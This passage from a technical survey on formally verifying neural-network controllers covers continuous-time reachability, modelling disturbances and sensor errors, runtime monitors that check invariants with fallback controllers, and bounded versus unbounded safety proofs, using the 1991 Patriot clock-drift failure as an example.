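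Proofs in differential dynamic logic already cover the time between decisions and can allow for irregular timing. In the robot example, the motion may continue for any time up to T before the next decision, so the proof holds as long as decisions are never more than T apart.

In *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) treat the controller as acting continuously. Their system steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. They divide the range of its two state variables into cells and replace the network near each cell with a linear function plus an error band. A reachability tool then computes where the aircraft can go during a short time step. If the aircraft could leave the region where the linear function is valid, even in the middle of the step, they enlarge the region and try again. Following the links between cells until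 no new ones appear gives a result with no time limit.

Part of their motivation was an odd result in earlier work on the same aircraft. Controlling the aircraft more often should make it safer, but doing so reduced the area that verifiers could prove safe, because each extra step added approximation error.

### What the model assumes about the world

The transition relation has to include disturbances and sensor errors, or the proof covers only the case where they never happen. Their effect can be much larger than that of rounding. In the two-car model, the lead car drives at a constant 28 m/s. If it can also brake at 1 m/s², it needs 392 metres to stop, while the car behind needs 648 metres from 36 m/s. A safe gap is then at least 256 metres, compared with 32.8 metres in the proof.

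Even small sensor errors can matter. With them included, the number of proofs for Bacci and colleagues' cruise controllers fell from 20 to 5. Teuber and colleagues note that many proofs in differential dynamic logic assume perfect sensing, actuation and computation to keep the analysis simple. Proofs that include errors normally need a bound on them, such as the limits on wind and sensor error in the lane-keeping proof.

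Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, assume that the estimated state differs from the true state by the worst possible error within fixed bounds at every moment. They argue that this loses no generality because the bounds can always be made wide enough. But someone has to know how wide the bounds must be, and wider bounds make safety harder to prove. Their guarantee also holds only for a fixed period.

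Cameras are especially hard to model. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues use a second neural network that generates an image of only 8 × 16 grey pixels from the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that represent variation in the surroundings. The proof covers only the images that the second network can generate, so it may not cover a wet runway or a dirty lens.

### Monitoring the invariant while the system runs

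A program can check some of these assumptions during operation. ModelPlex, which derives the formulas for VerSAILLE, can produce two kinds of monitor, one of which, the controller monitor, tests whether each action obeys the envelope. For a simple car in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, the main condition is p + T·v > 0, where p is the position and v is the newly chosen velocity. The test doesn't need the network's weights.

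*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains that a model monitor tests whether the observed motion is possible under the model's equations. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) bases its recovery guarantees on the inductive invariant, because a state inside the invariant is safe now and can stay safe. *ModelGuard* (2021) checks whether any allowed parameter values could have made a model produce the recorded data, and it can do this for neural-network models without knowing their internal structure.

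Monitoring the invariant gives an earlier warning than monitoring the safety property. Suppose the lead car slows unexpectedly and then holds its speed, leaving a gap of 30 metres and a closing speed of 8 m/s. The state is now outside the braking-distance invariant, and braking at 1 m/s² would lead to a collision six seconds later. An emergency brake of 1.1 m/s², applied immediately, would prevent the collision, but a monitor for d > 0 would trigger only on impact.

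Zhu and colleagues use an invariant to decide when to override the network. They search for a simple controller that imitates the network, such as a linear formula in the pendulum's angle and angular velocity, and prove an invariant for that simple controller. The network stays in control as long as the predicted next state is inside the invariant. Otherwise the simple controller takes over. This usually adds a few per cent to the running time, and in the pendulum simulations the simple controller never took over.

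The network needs no proof in this arrangement, but the prediction and the backup controller still depend on the model, so both may be wrong if the brakes fail. Warnings can still help improve the controller afterwards. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (2024) monitors a network together with its certificate and uses the warnings as new training data for both.

Interpolation suits monitoring better than k-induction because it produces an explicit formula for the invariant. With k-induction, checking whether a state is in the implied set Sₖ requires simulating the model k − 1 steps ahead for every choice the environment could make.

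### Do these gaps matter more for proofs without a time limit?

Rounding and small disturbances matter more if the invariant has no margin. Over fifty steps of the undamped rotation, 32-bit errors move the state outward by about 0.000003, which a bounded proof can easily allow for. An unbounded proof has to allow for the total error over any number of steps, and that total can keep growing forever if the system doesn't contract. If it contracts enough, one check that includes the error covers every step, so these errors are no more of a problem for an unbounded proof than for a bounded one.

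Rare events are harder to handle. Suppose a sensor error exceeds its assumed bound once in a million steps on average. The chance of this in a 50-step run is 0.005%, but at ten steps per second it happens about once every 28 hours. The assumption behind a proof for all time will therefore eventually fail, which is a strong reason to combine such a proof with a monitor.

The time between steps matters about equally for both kinds of proof. If anything, it causes more difficulty for a bounded proof, because shorter steps require more copies of the network to cover the same number of seconds.

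In 1991, a Patriot missile-defence system failed to stop an incoming missile because a tiny timing error had built up as the system ran. According to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US government's auditors, the system's computer lost precision when it converted its clock reading. The error grew from 0.0034 seconds after one hour to 0.3433 seconds after 100 hours, by which time the radar was looking 687 metres away from the right place. The missile killed 28 Americans. The Patriot's designers had expected it to run for only a few hours at one location, and restarting it every few hours would have reset the clock and prevented the failure.

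Restarting in effect turned an unlimited run into a series of short ones. This works for a clock, but restarting a cruise controller doesn't move the cars further apart. Bounded proofs cover a long drive only if each one shows that its run ends in a state from which the next may start, which again requires an invariant.
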